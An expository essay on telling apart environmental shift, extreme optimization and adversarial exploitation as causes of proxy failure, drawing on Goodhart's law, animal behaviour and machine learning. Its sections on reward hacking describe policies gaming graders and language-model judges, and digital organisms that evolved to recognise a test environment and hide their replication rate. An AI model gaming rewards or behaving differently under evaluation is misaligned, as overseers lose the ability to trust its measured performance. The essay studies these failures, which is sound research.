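# Empirical tests for telling environmental shift, extreme optimization and adversarial exploitation apart

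## Three ways a proxy fails

A proxy is a signal that a person, an animal or a machine follows in place of something harder to observe. Schools track test scores in place of learning, and many animals track sweetness in place of nutrition. A proxy fails when the link between the signal and the thing it stood for breaks down. Economists usually discuss proxy failure as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone tries to use them for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell described a similar problem. *Building less-flawed metrics* explains that Campbell saw people exploit the metrics around them, whereas Goodhart was concerned with inferences that break down when the rules of a system change.

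Similar failures turn up in ecology and machine learning, and *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) asks whether they share one underlying mechanism or only resemble each other. Someone who wants to repair a particular proxy has the narrower problem of working out why it failed. The environment may have changed, selection on the signal may have gone too far, or someone else may be profiting from triggering the signal. These causes can be very hard to tell apart from the outside.

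*Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post by Garrabrant (2017), gives a simple example. Suppose a basketball coach has to choose players without seeing them play, and chooses by height. Playing ability is the *goal*, which is whatever a preference, rule or training process is meant to secure, such as offspring, health or correct answers. Height is the *proxy*. The coach learned to trust it by watching people of ordinary height, and those heights are the *natural range*, the proxy values over which the link between proxy and goal formed.

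If the league now lowers the basket to shoulder height, tall players lose most of their advantage, although the coach chooses exactly as before and every applicant is honest. This is *environmental shift*, in which the surroundings change but selection gets no stronger and no one exploits the proxy. In a real case, sea turtles on beaches near hotels may head inland because they mistake the hotel lights for the moon over the ocean (National Geographic, 2013), and the hotels gain nothing when this happens.

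A proxy can also fail when the basket stays the same but the coach searches harder for height. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly someone selects for a high proxy value, and picking the tallest person on record applies far more of it than picking the tallest of ten. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. *Extreme optimization* is this kind of failure, in which selection reaches proxy values that no longer track the goal.

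Finally, applicants might lie about their height. In *adversarial exploitation*, another party with a different goal, the *exploiter*, gains from triggering the proxy and adapts to do so. The usual biological example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other species' nests and leaves the hosts to feed its chicks. In all three versions, the coach ends up with a losing team that looked tall on paper.

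### The four categories of Manheim and Garrabrant

The standard classification, from Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), differs from this one. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal $G$ and so allows only states of the world whose metric $M$ exceeds some threshold. They distinguish four ways this goes wrong: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

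Regressional error needs nothing except noise. If $M = G + \text{noise}$, then a very high $M$ probably reflects both a high $G$ and a lucky draw. With goal and noise independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the expected goal at a proxy value $m$ is

$$E[G \mid M=m] = m \cdot \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

When the two variances are equal, a proxy value of 2 implies an expected goal value of 1, and a proxy value of 6 implies an expected goal value of 3. The gap grows from 1 to 3, but the expected goal value also rises, so the highest proxy value is still the best choice. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this error "cannot be avoided" with any inexact metric. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critical reply to Garrabrant's post, denies that this is Goodhart's law at all, because the proxy was imperfect before anyone selected on it and selection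 made it no worse.

Whichever naming one chooses, every test has to rule out regressional error, because noise alone predicts a widening gap between proxy and goal. Evidence for any of the three mechanisms has to show the goal falling below the level that noise predicts.

Extremal failure comes in two forms. In model insufficiency, someone fits a simple relationship, such as a straight line, to data whose curvature is too slight to notice, and selection then moves to values where the curvature dominates. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads systematically low above the speeds it was designed for. Garrabrant adds a geometric version, in which proxy and goal rise together across a cloud of points cut off at a large circle. The highest-proxy point among a few dozen draws will probably have a good goal value too. With an astronomical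 number of draws from the same cloud, the highest-proxy point lies on the edge of the circle, where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is only average.

Causal failure occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. A person who takes up basketball to grow taller makes this mistake, and so does a regulator who raises test scores by editing them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that this failure can be recognized because it disappears when one selects cases where the proxy is already high instead of making it high.

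Adversarial failure requires a second agent. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the regulator selects on $M_R = G_R + X$, where $X$ is error. The agent sees this and selects on $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, where $G_A$ is the agent's own goal. If $X$ is centred on zero, $M_A$ and $G_A$ are uncorrelated over the whole population, so a survey taken before the regulator selects would show no sign of a problem. But the regulator's selection favours states with high $X$, and among those states the correlation is positive, so the agent's selection on $M_A$ then advances $G_A$.

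| Category | What breaks the link | Corresponding mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection picks up noise along with the goal | None (baseline) |
| Extremal | Selection leaves the natural range | Extreme optimization |
| Causal | Someone moves the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal | Closest to extreme optimization if the optimizer does it; adversarial exploitation if another party does |
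| Adversarial | Another agent works the proxy for its own goal | Adversarial exploitation |
| No category | The surroundings change by themselves | Environmental shift |

The causal row fits extreme optimization only loosely. A regulator who changes a single grade from C to B breaks the link between the proxy and the goal at an ordinary proxy value. Extreme optimization is still the closest category, because the optimizer's own action causes the damage, which ends when the optimizer stops.

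The original scheme has no separate category for environmental shift because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimization causes, and the turtles are not optimizing any harder than their ancestors did. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, which Mateusz wrote at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, does include environmental shift. Its "transfer failure" category covers cases where an agent's understanding of cause and effect was right when the agent learned it but out of date by the time the agent acted. The category includes both changed environments and processes that optimize against the agent, and the post treats adversarial failure as a special case of a changed environment.

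### Supernormal stimuli, mismatch and traps

Biology has its own terms for failed proxies, but they are not diagnoses. A *supernormal stimulus* is an exaggerated signal that draws a stronger response than the natural one. It exists when the *response curve*, a plot of response strength against stimulus strength, is still rising beyond the natural range.

The definition does not specify how the exaggerated signal came about. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* applies the term to both the begging calls of cuckoo chicks and heavily sweetened drinks. The calls do not work on every host. In the playback test in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, barn swallows did not feed more when they heard them. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* applies the term to chocolate, whose producers have tuned their recipes for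 maximal effect. But such a preference can also arise without a second party. The fish in *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* choose among the shells of dead snails, which cannot evolve to exploit them. The paper gives two ways the preference could arise. Under natural conditions, the benefit of preferring slight exaggeration may have outweighed the occasional harm from excess, or the stimulus may trigger a bias in the animal's senses.

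*Evolutionary mismatch* is broader still. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) defines it as a deviation in the environment that stops or hinders biological traits from producing their selected effects, the effects for which evolution favoured them. Elisabeth Lloyd and colleagues had earlier included harm in the definition, but Cofnas leaves it out because a deviation can be good for the organism. For example, a mouse's traits for escaping cats do nothing where there are no cats, but the mouse is better off there.

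He distinguishes four types. In the first, a trait fails to develop, as when thalidomide in the womb stunts a child's arms. In the second, the trait develops but is useless, like the pale camouflage of peppered moths after pollution killed the lichen on the trees. In the third, the organism misrepresents its environment. In the fourth, it represents the environment correctly but responds in a way that no longer works. Supernormal stimuli appear only under misrepresentation, and the thalidomide case involves no proxy.

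Even within misrepresentation, Cofnas's examples involve different mechanisms. Some bacteria find oxygen-poor water by following the earth's magnetic field downwards, and would swim the wrong way in the opposite hemisphere, which is a case of environmental shift. Another example is the suburban lawn, which is greener and more even than any grass on the ancestral savannah, and which people maintain with herbicides that can damage their health. This looks much more like extreme optimization, because the people who respond to the signal also push it past its natural range.

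Ecologists also use the term *evolutionary trap*. *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) defines these traps as cases where rapid environmental change leads animals to prefer resources that reduce their fitness. Most of the traps that worry conservationists are accidental, but Robertson et al. (2017) review traps that people set on purpose to control pests. Pest controllers who set these traps are exploiting the animals' preferences. Calling something a supernormal stimulus, a mismatch or a trap therefore doesn't identify the mechanism behind it.

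### Graders and reward hacking

In machine learning the proxy is usually a number that a computer assigns. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the *policy*, produces answers to a task, and a *grader* gives each answer a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. The grader may be a learned reward model (a second model that predicts human preferences), a language model acting as judge, or a suite of software tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes $r^*(x,y)$ for what the developers want from output $y$ on prompt $x$ and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ for the reward that training uses instead, and calls the difference $r^* - \tilde{r}$ the proxy gap.

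*Reward hacking* is earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) compares it to a student copying someone else's homework to get a good mark. The survey also cites a stricter, formal definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues, which requires that optimizing the proxy lower the expected true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run on legal reasoning in which the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed flat near zero. This is reward hacking under the first definition but arguably not under the second.

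### The objection to "adversarial"

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the fourfold scheme mixes two kinds of definition. Regressional and extremal failure, and perhaps causal failure, are defined statistically, by how two variables relate, while adversarial failure is defined in terms of agents and what they want. This matters for testing because it is hard to show that categories defined in different terms exclude one another or cover every case. Its author has "sort of made" peace with the mixture, having concluded that no single formalism fits the whole phenomenon.

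I think the objection has more force than that concession suggests.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that an adversary works through the other effects, by pushing the metric to extremes, making the noise worse or intervening on causes. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes "accidental steering", in which several parties each push a metric by a safe amount but together push it past the safe boundary. Nobody intends harm, and the result looks like an ordinary single-agent failure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reads the reward-hacking literature as agreeing that the gap between proxy and goal is a property of the proxy and not of the optimizer's intent. If all this is right, the joint statistics of proxy and goal cannot reveal an exploiter.

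The solution is to intervene on the suspected agent by changing the effects of its actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right is an agent, because it will start going left if the experimenter moves most of the cheese to the left and gives it time to learn. If the experimenter instead moves the cheese once, without warning, the mouse will go right as usual and the test will wrongly classify it as a non-agent.

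The coach could run this test by no longer choosing applicants by height, announcing the change, and seeing whether they stop lying about their height. The test would give the opposite result on the beach, because hotels would not re-aim their lamps if turtles stopped following them.

It also matters what one counts as the suspected exploiter. Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement-learning process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which is frozen and cannot adapt. A test for exploitation in training therefore has to let training continue after the change. Similarly, a cuckoo lineage may adapt over many generations even if no individual chick changes its behaviour.

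Adaptation alone does not prove exploitation, because the parties in accidental steering also adapt, each to its own circumstances. The experimenter must also show that the suspect gains from triggering the proxy and that its behaviour changes with that gain. This makes "adversarial" a testable category but not an exclusive one, because an exploiter may well work through extreme values, and the failure is then both adversarial and a case of extreme optimization.

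### Why the mechanism matters for the remedy

The remedy for the turtles is to shade the lamps. Weaker selection would not help them, because selection did not cause the problem. *Goodhart Taxonomy* does recommend weaker selection for extreme optimization. It suggests choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it falls outside the region where the proxy was learned. One method is quantilization, which picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best one.

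Adversarial exploitation needs a different remedy, because the exploiter responds to the remedy. If the coach starts measuring applicants' height, they may wear thick insoles. A change on one side that undoes the other side's defence or attack is a *counter-adaptation*. Biologists look for it with *time-shift experiments*, which test one party against its opponent's past, present and future forms. Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret, but says very little is known about defences that would hold against a highly capable adversary. Mateusz notes that precautions against ordinary noise will probably fail once somebody is choosing the noise.

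The same issue arises with graders. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) separates a "Goodhart regime", where the policy shifts effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation measures, from a "Campbell regime", where it also produces outputs that are harder to assess. In the Goodhart regime, developers can improve outcomes by improving the evaluation. The paper's account of the Campbell regime is only conjecture, but in that regime the policy would be reducing the grader's coverage while developers improved the grader.

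## What each mechanism predicts, and which predictions overlap

Watching a proxy fail is not enough to tell the three mechanisms apart. Engineers who maintain prediction models have a similar problem with *concept drift*, a change over time in the data a model receives. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) point out that drifts with different causes can look identical in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, even though they need different repairs. One of their examples is a treatment that doctors give mostly to sicker patients, who are less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes, the treatment's apparent benefit can change too, even though its effect on a patient of given severity has not. If nobody recorded severity, observational data alone cannot show that the change came from the mix of cases.

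Where the predictions overlap, an investigator can tell the mechanisms apart by changing something and measuring how the failure rate responds. The investigator can restore the old environment, weaken selection by the chooser (whoever or whatever selects on the proxy), remove the suspected exploiter, or close the particular flaw that lets bad choices through while everything else keeps running.

### An invented example

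This example and its numbers are invented. A canteen buyer wants ripe tomatoes and uses a camera to find the reddest crates in a market. Redness is a noisy guide to ripeness, so about 5% of her crates have always been bad. Now 60% are bad. The market has new lamps, the camera scans thousands of crates, and one wholesaler supplies most of the stock. Any of these three could explain the increase.

In the environmental-shift world, the new lamps cast a reddish light that makes ripe and unripe tomatoes look alike. The buyer has used her camera the same way for years, and the wholesaler is honest. In the extreme-optimization world, she used to take the reddest of ten crates and now takes the reddest of thousands, where the tomatoes are overripe and starting to rot. In the exploitation world, the wholesaler has begun dyeing cheap unripe tomatoes, and he dyes most of his stock.

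The table gives the percentage of her crates that are bad after each intervention.

| Intervention | Environmental shift | Extreme optimization | Adversarial exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Restore the old environment (refit the old lamps) | 5 | 55 | 55 |
| Weaken the chooser's selection (accept any fairly red crate) | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Remove the exploiter (bar the wholesaler) | 60 | 60 | 5 |
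| Close the flaw, leave the rest running | 5, stable | 5, climbing back to 50 | 5, climbing back to 50 |

Refitting the old lamps solves the problem in the world where the new lamps caused it. In the other two worlds, the new lamps distort colours only slightly, so refitting the old ones recovers 5 points, and the rot or the dye causes the remaining damage.

The buyer now selects less strictly, taking crates at random from the reddest tenth of the market. In the extreme-optimization world, few of these crates are rotting, so the failure rate drops to 5%. Under the misleading lamps, all crates look alike, so her choice is random however strict she is, and the failure rate stays at 60%, the share of unripe crates in the market. In the exploitation world, most crates at every shade of red hold dyed tomatoes, and selecting less strictly yields only a few more undyed crates.

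This row of the table is the most fragile. If the lamps made unripe tomatoes look redder than ripe ones, choosing the reddest would be worse than choosing at random, and weaker selection would help even though selection hadn't caused the problem. Timing matters too, because the wholesaler only dyes tomatoes while redness sells. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which may not be true, that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Those people would have no reason to keep breeding cobras once the bounty ended. Weaker selection could likewise eventually stop the dyeing, so the 55% figure only holds if the investigator measures before the wholesaler reacts.

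Barring the wholesaler reduces failures only if he is cheating, which is the case of adversarial exploitation. Under environmental shift or extreme optimization, other growers replace his supply and their tomatoes fail just as often.

Each of these three interventions lowers the failure rate to 5% in exactly one world, so an investigator who could carry out all three could tell the worlds apart with no other test. Often they can't carry out all three, since nobody can, for example, rebuild the environment in which human tastes evolved. Closing the flaw is usually much easier, so it matters how much an investigator can learn from it.

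### Failures that come back

The buyer can fix the flaw in any of the three worlds. She can put a colour filter over the lens to correct for the lamps, reject crates with soft fruit, or wipe a few tomatoes with a solvent that lifts the dye. Each fix at first lowers the failure rate to 5%.

The filter keeps working because the lamps don't change in response to it. But searching thousands of crates for the reddest *firm* tomatoes now turns up a tasteless variety with dark skin, and the wholesaler finds a dye that the solvent doesn't remove. In these last two worlds, the failure rate climbs back to 50%.

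A failure that returns after a fix rules out a static shift, in which the environment changes only once. It does not distinguish an optimizer from an adversary, because both keep looking for other ways to reach a high proxy value.

The distinction between hard and soft interventions, which Barboza and colleagues take from causal model theory, helps explain this. A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value and cuts it off from its usual causes. A soft intervention changes how the variable responds to its causes without removing the connection. Barring the wholesaler is a hard intervention because his actions can no longer affect what the buyer's camera records. The solvent test is a soft intervention because his actions still affect how red the crates look, though by a different route.

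Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how a failure can return when there is only an optimizer. For example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to administer heroin. They add a penalty for heroin, and it plans to use cocaine instead. In general, if a search settles on an option $X$ and someone blocks it, the next-best option may be a very similar $X'$ that the block does not cover. Arbital gives three preconditions: the search must continue after the block, the range of options must be too rich for anyone to list everything that resembles $X$, and the system must lack a complete specification of what people value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because a player can check every square and confirm that a ban on the centre leaves no near-equivalent open.

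Researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by selecting the highest scorers run into this regularly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of their anecdotes, describes Krcah's attempt to breed creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better, but instead of jumping, they used a body made of a heavy head on a long pole and kicked the foot of the pole into the air as they fell over. In another project, physicists supplied a model of the forces between carbon atoms, and a search for low-energy structures put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists patched the model, the next results broke a different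 physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Nobody was working against the researchers in either project.

The same collection also includes fixes that held. In one experiment, simulated animals had to learn which objects were edible, but food and poison always alternated, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and reversed their last response. Randomizing the order solved the problem. A stable fix is weaker evidence than a failed one because it fits both a static shift and a search that has no easy alternatives left.

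A failure rate can stay steady even while two sides are adapting to each other. *Complex adaptive responses during antagonistic coevolution* (Bérénos, Schmid-Hempel and Wegner, 2012), a study of a flour beetle and its parasite, notes that counter-adaptation on one side can mask adaptation on the other. If the buyer changed her solvent every time the wholesaler changed his dye, her failure rate might stay at 5% for years and the fix would look stable. The test therefore works only if she makes one fix and doesn't change it afterward.

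### Telling an optimizer from an adversary

Machine-learning researchers disagree about when optimization becomes adversarial. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a learning system as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", although it notes that the reward function is typically a static object that cannot respond. This usage would make almost any strong optimizer an adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls a policy adversarial only if it actively manipulates the proxy, and assumes that the models in its experiments were not capable enough to do so.

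Relaxing the buyer's search and barring the wholesaler, one at a time, gives a more definite answer. Suppose the buyer's failure rate has climbed back to 50% after a fix. If her search is responsible, relaxing it will lower the rate to about 5%, and barring the wholesaler will have no effect. If the wholesaler is responsible, barring him will lower the rate, and relaxing the search will make little difference, at least at first.

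Another anecdote from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* shows why apparent cunning is a poor substitute for this test. Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, without letting them evolve to replicate faster. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Every test used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop replicating.

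When the researcher randomized the inputs, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. The researcher finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

In this system, mutation and selection were enough to produce what looks like deception without any planning, so deceptive behaviour is not evidence that something planned it.

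Still, Ofria's organisms replicate by themselves, unlike Krcah's jumpers, so selection for speed would continue if Ofria switched off his test. Playing dead would then bring no advantage and should disappear. The jumpers are options in the experimenter's search and reproduce only when the experimenter's program picks them, so without the program there is no selection. Ofria's lineages gain from passing the test and adapt to pass it, which makes them exploiters in the same sense as a cuckoo lineage, while the jumpers are not.

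Which flaw fails first may also help distinguish extreme optimization from adversarial exploitation. An informed adversary would presumably attack a judge's weakest point first, but Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that policies trained against a language-model judge often started elsewhere.

The test needs two processes that can be stopped separately. In an ordinary training run, the same updates carry out both the developers' selection on the grader's score and the policy's adaptation to the grader. Stopping training stops both, so the result cannot show which description is right.

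Even where there are two sides, stopping one from evolving can change the other. In *Host–Pathogen Coevolution*, Masri, Branca and colleagues (2015) kept frozen stocks of a nematode worm and a bacterium that infects it. In one treatment, the two evolved together. In two others, only one side evolved, and the researchers replaced its opponent at every transfer with the original form from the freezer. In two controls, each species evolved alone.

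The bacteria generally kept their ability to kill worms when both sides evolved. They lost it when they evolved without worms, and against unchanging worms it declined for a time. More than half of the bacterial populations facing unchanging worms died out, which did not happen under coevolution. The researchers passed on bacteria only from dead worms, so a population that stopped killing was lost. Freezing one side of an experiment may therefore change how the other behaves. This matters most in long experiments, where that response may change the failure rate.

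### Why the causes of a compound failure do not add up

Each of the three worlds in the example has a single cause, which makes them unusually simple. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that an adversary can manipulate a few cases with extreme proxy values more easily than it can manipulate all of them. Suppose the wholesaler dyes only one crate in 200, but dyes it a deeper red than almost any natural tomato. The buyer's camera picks the reddest crates, so dyed ones fill a little over half of her order, and 60% of her crates are again bad.

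If she bars the wholesaler, the failure rate falls from 60% to 10%. If she lets him stay but chooses at random from the reddest tenth of the market, only about one crate in twenty is dyed, and the rate also falls to 10%. The dye and the strict selection each "explain" 50 of the 60 points, so their shares add up to 100 points, which is more than the total failure rate.

Most of these failures happen only when someone dyes a crate and a strict search then picks it out of thousands. Removing either cause prevents these bad purchases, so adding the two effects counts them twice.

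To divide the failure properly, she also has to find out what happens when she removes both causes. Say the rate then falls to 5%. The part that needs both is

$$F_{\text{both}} - F_{\text{dye only}} - F_{\text{search only}} + F_{\text{neither}} = 60 - 10 - 10 + 5 = 45$$

where each $F$ is the percentage of bad crates with those causes present. That leaves 5 points for the dye alone, 5 for the strict search alone and 5 for ordinary noise, which makes 60 in total.

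Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) cites figures in which five risk factors account for 115.8% of deaths from oesophageal cancer. It uses the calculation above, weighted by how many people have each exposure, to divide up deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan. Smoking alone accounts for 19.7%, chewing betel quid alone for 18.5%, the combination for 27.1% and neither for 34.7%. Ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6% of the deaths and ending smoking would prevent 46.8%, because either change would also prevent the deaths that need both habits. These two figures sum to 92.4%, but ending both habits would prevent only 65.3%.

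Shares can also fail to add up because of the formula. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that never occur in the same person, so they cannot interact. The standard formula attributes 16.7% of cases to one and 37.5% to the other, a sum of 54.2%, although the two together account for only about 44%. The sum is too high because the formula calculates each share as if everybody else were unexposed, which makes the total number of cases too small and the share too large. Investigators should check the denominators before inferring an interaction from shares that don't add up.

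The opposite error is probably more dangerous for anyone who removes suspected causes one at a time. Suppose the lamps make unripe tomatoes look ripe, the wholesaler also dyes them, and either alone would be enough to make the camera misclassify them. Refitting only the lamps would leave the failure rate at 60%, and so would barring only the wholesaler. Each cause would appear to have no effect, and the rate would fall to 5% only if both were removed.

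The formula now gives $60 - 60 - 60 + 5 = -55$, which cannot be a share. Lee and Wu make assumptions that rule out negative shares, and they say these assumptions are difficult to check. The safe design tests the causes in every combination, which takes four conditions for two suspected causes and eight for three.

### When one mechanism changes the conditions for another

All three mechanisms can push a system outside the natural range, so failures there are not enough to diagnose extreme optimization. New lamps, a search through thousands of crates, or a bottle of dye can each expose the camera to colours it has never recorded. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a car detector trained only on sunny days, which receives unfamiliar images when it snows, without any stronger selection or an adversary.

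It is more useful to check which cases have changed. Under environmental shift, such as a change in the market's lamps, every crate looks different. Under extreme optimization, the market looks the same as before and only the buyer's purchases change. Under adversarial exploitation, the change is confined to crates from someone who gains by it. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) gives three marks of adversarial drift in systems such as attack detectors: only the malicious cases change, the change depends on which classifier the defender is using, and the change always works towards defeating that classifier. The dependence arises because attackers probe the classifier before trying to get past it. It is less distinctive than it sounds, since an optimizer with no adversary also ends up wherever its particular proxy is wrong.

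An exploiter can also work by changing the environment. Suppose the wholesaler paid the market to install the reddish lamps. Putting the old lamps back would bring the failure rate down to 5%, just as in the shift world, and barring him while leaving the reddish lamps in place would not lower it. Both results suggest an environmental shift. The two cases would differ later, if he were still around to have the old lamps replaced again. So after restoring an environment, an investigator has to check whether it stays restored and, if it doesn't, find out who changed it.

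The chooser can also change the environment. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a regulator who chooses windmill sites by wind speed and builds so many in one area that they alter the wind. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies learning algorithms that do this, such as a news recommender whose suggestions change the mix of people who use it. The recommender may then score better because its own optimization has made its audience easier to predict.

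*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for drift caused by a model's own predictions. The system temporarily ignores its usual model and assigns labels by a fixed pattern, for example "yes" to every case in one range of values and "no" to every case in another. Each time it has labeled a set number of cases, it swaps the labels. If the population responds to predictions, each kind of case should become more or less common depending on the label it is currently getting. If the drift has another cause, the swaps should make no systematic difference.

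In simulations of 100,000 cases each, the test usually detected such feedback when it was strong enough, and it raised false alarms in at most 20% of runs without feedback. It also worked when there was unrelated drift, unless sudden changes came faster than the swaps. Two standard drift detectors could not distinguish the two sources of drift, even in principle, because they only detect that something has changed.

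In the tomato market, this test distinguishes lamps that changed on their own from a market that responds to the buyer's actions. It would not show whether the response is exploitation, because fraudsters respond to predictions and so do honest borrowers who apply for loans because people like them have been getting them.

The test also has practical limits. It failed on a dataset of credit-card transactions in which only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. It has to run before a population has fully adapted to a model, because after that the population's composition stops changing and there is no drift to detect. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real-world data with known feedback of this kind, so they added the feedback to existing datasets. Users of the test also have to misclassify some cases on purpose, which a lender or a hospital may not be willing to do.

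## Animal experiments with stimuli beyond the natural range

Since the 1930s, ethologists have used dummy eggs, dummy mates and painted mouths to test how animals respond to stimuli that never occurred in their natural environment. These experiments extend the response curve past the natural range.

### Measuring a response curve

The experimenter first has to establish the natural range, for example by measuring a feature such as length in a wild sample. The experimenter can then make dummies at even steps across that range and past its ends, offer them to the animals, count how often each one is chosen and fit a curve to the counts.

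If the curve is flat, the animals ignore the feature, and exaggerating it will not attract them. A peaked curve reaches its highest point inside the tested range and then falls. Gross exaggeration puts these animals off, but mild exaggeration can still attract them more than any natural stimulus if the peak lies a little beyond the natural range. An open-ended curve is still rising at the most extreme dummy. The animals would probably prefer something even more extreme, but the experiment can't show whether or where the curve turns down. A peaked curve will therefore look open-ended if the experimenter stops testing before the peak.

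Natural selection can easily leave a preference curve open-ended. Suppose no egg in a population is ever longer than 8 cm. A bird that prefers longer eggs without limit and one that prefers longer eggs only up to 8 cm will make the same choices and raise the same number of chicks, so selection cannot favour either.

To show that the proxy has failed, researchers have to measure the goal as well as the response, for instance by counting the surviving young of animals that chose the exaggerated option. A response curve alone is not enough, because a preference for unnaturally large things does no harm if the large things are just as good.

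### Peak shift

Animals can also learn to prefer exaggerated stimuli. If an experimenter rewards a bird for pecking at one stimulus but not at a similar one, the bird often responds most strongly to a stimulus it never saw in training. This stimulus lies beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this effect *peak shift*.

The usual explanation combines two curves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pecking at a 10 cm disc brings food and pecking at an 8 cm disc brings nothing. The food builds up a tendency to peck, which is strongest at 10 cm and weaker for discs further from that size. The lack of food builds up a tendency to hold back, which is strongest at 8 cm and fades in the same way. The bird's response to a disc $x$ cm wide is the difference between the two:

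$$R(x) = 100\,e^{-(x-10)^2/8} - 60\,e^{-(x-8)^2/8}$$

At 8 cm the tendency to peck and the tendency to hold back nearly cancel, and the response is about 1. The response is 64 at 10 cm, the size that brought food, peaks at 70 at about 10.7 cm, and falls to 30 at 13 cm. The peak lies beyond 10 cm because the tendency to peck is at its maximum at 10 cm and hardly drops for a slightly larger disc, while the tendency to hold back is still falling steeply.

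This explanation predicts that if the unrewarded disc is 12 cm wide instead of 8 cm, the peak will move down to about 9.3 cm, and the bird will prefer discs smaller than the rewarded one. If birds prefer larger discs whether the unrewarded disc was the smaller or the larger of the two, that preference must have some other cause.

Some size preferences appear before an animal has had much chance to learn. In *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, 35 newly hatched chicks first approached a large stimulus and 11 a smaller one. Peak shift cannot explain this, since nobody had trained the chicks to tell the two apart. The preference did not appear in a second experiment, where 16 chicks went first to the large stimulus and 24 to the smaller ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

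### Gull eggs and dummy males

Herring gulls will roll an egg back into the nest if they find it outside, so an experimenter can easily test what they accept as an egg. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends made about 200 dummy eggs and took them to a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. According to *Baerends' eggs*, a University of Groningen museum page about the work, the gulls ignored flat dummies and showed little interest in square ones, but tried very hard to retrieve big ones with rounded corners.

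Baerends and his colleague R. H. Drent continued this research over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. Ruwet (1999) reports in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* that they offered the gulls dummy eggs in pairs. Each pair shows only which of two eggs a gull prefers, so building a curve takes many overlapping pairs.

They did find a dummy that gulls preferred to one of their own eggs. It was slightly larger than a real egg and more finely speckled, according to Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*. According to the Groningen page, however, gulls paid little attention to spots or colour. The evidence for size is firmer because both accounts agree on it, though the Groningen page was written for museum visitors and may have left out a small effect of speckling.

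Davies also points out that cuckoo eggs tend to be larger and more finely speckled than their hosts' eggs, like the dummy egg the gulls liked most. Cuckoos may exploit a similar preference in their hosts. The common cuckoo mainly targets small songbirds, so it has no obvious way to have shaped the preferences of gulls. If songbirds share the gulls' preference, they may have had it before any cuckoo exploited it.

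Female three-spined sticklebacks show a similar preference during courtship, when they follow a male as he circles. In one experiment, two dummy males of different sizes moved on a carousel that roughly imitated this circling. Females followed the larger dummy more, even though it was 25% longer than the largest males in their population.

The females still courted the smaller dummy, dividing their courtship between the two in proportion to size. Each dummy's projected area, roughly the size of its silhouette, best predicted the split. This held both for females that followed a lot and for those that followed little.

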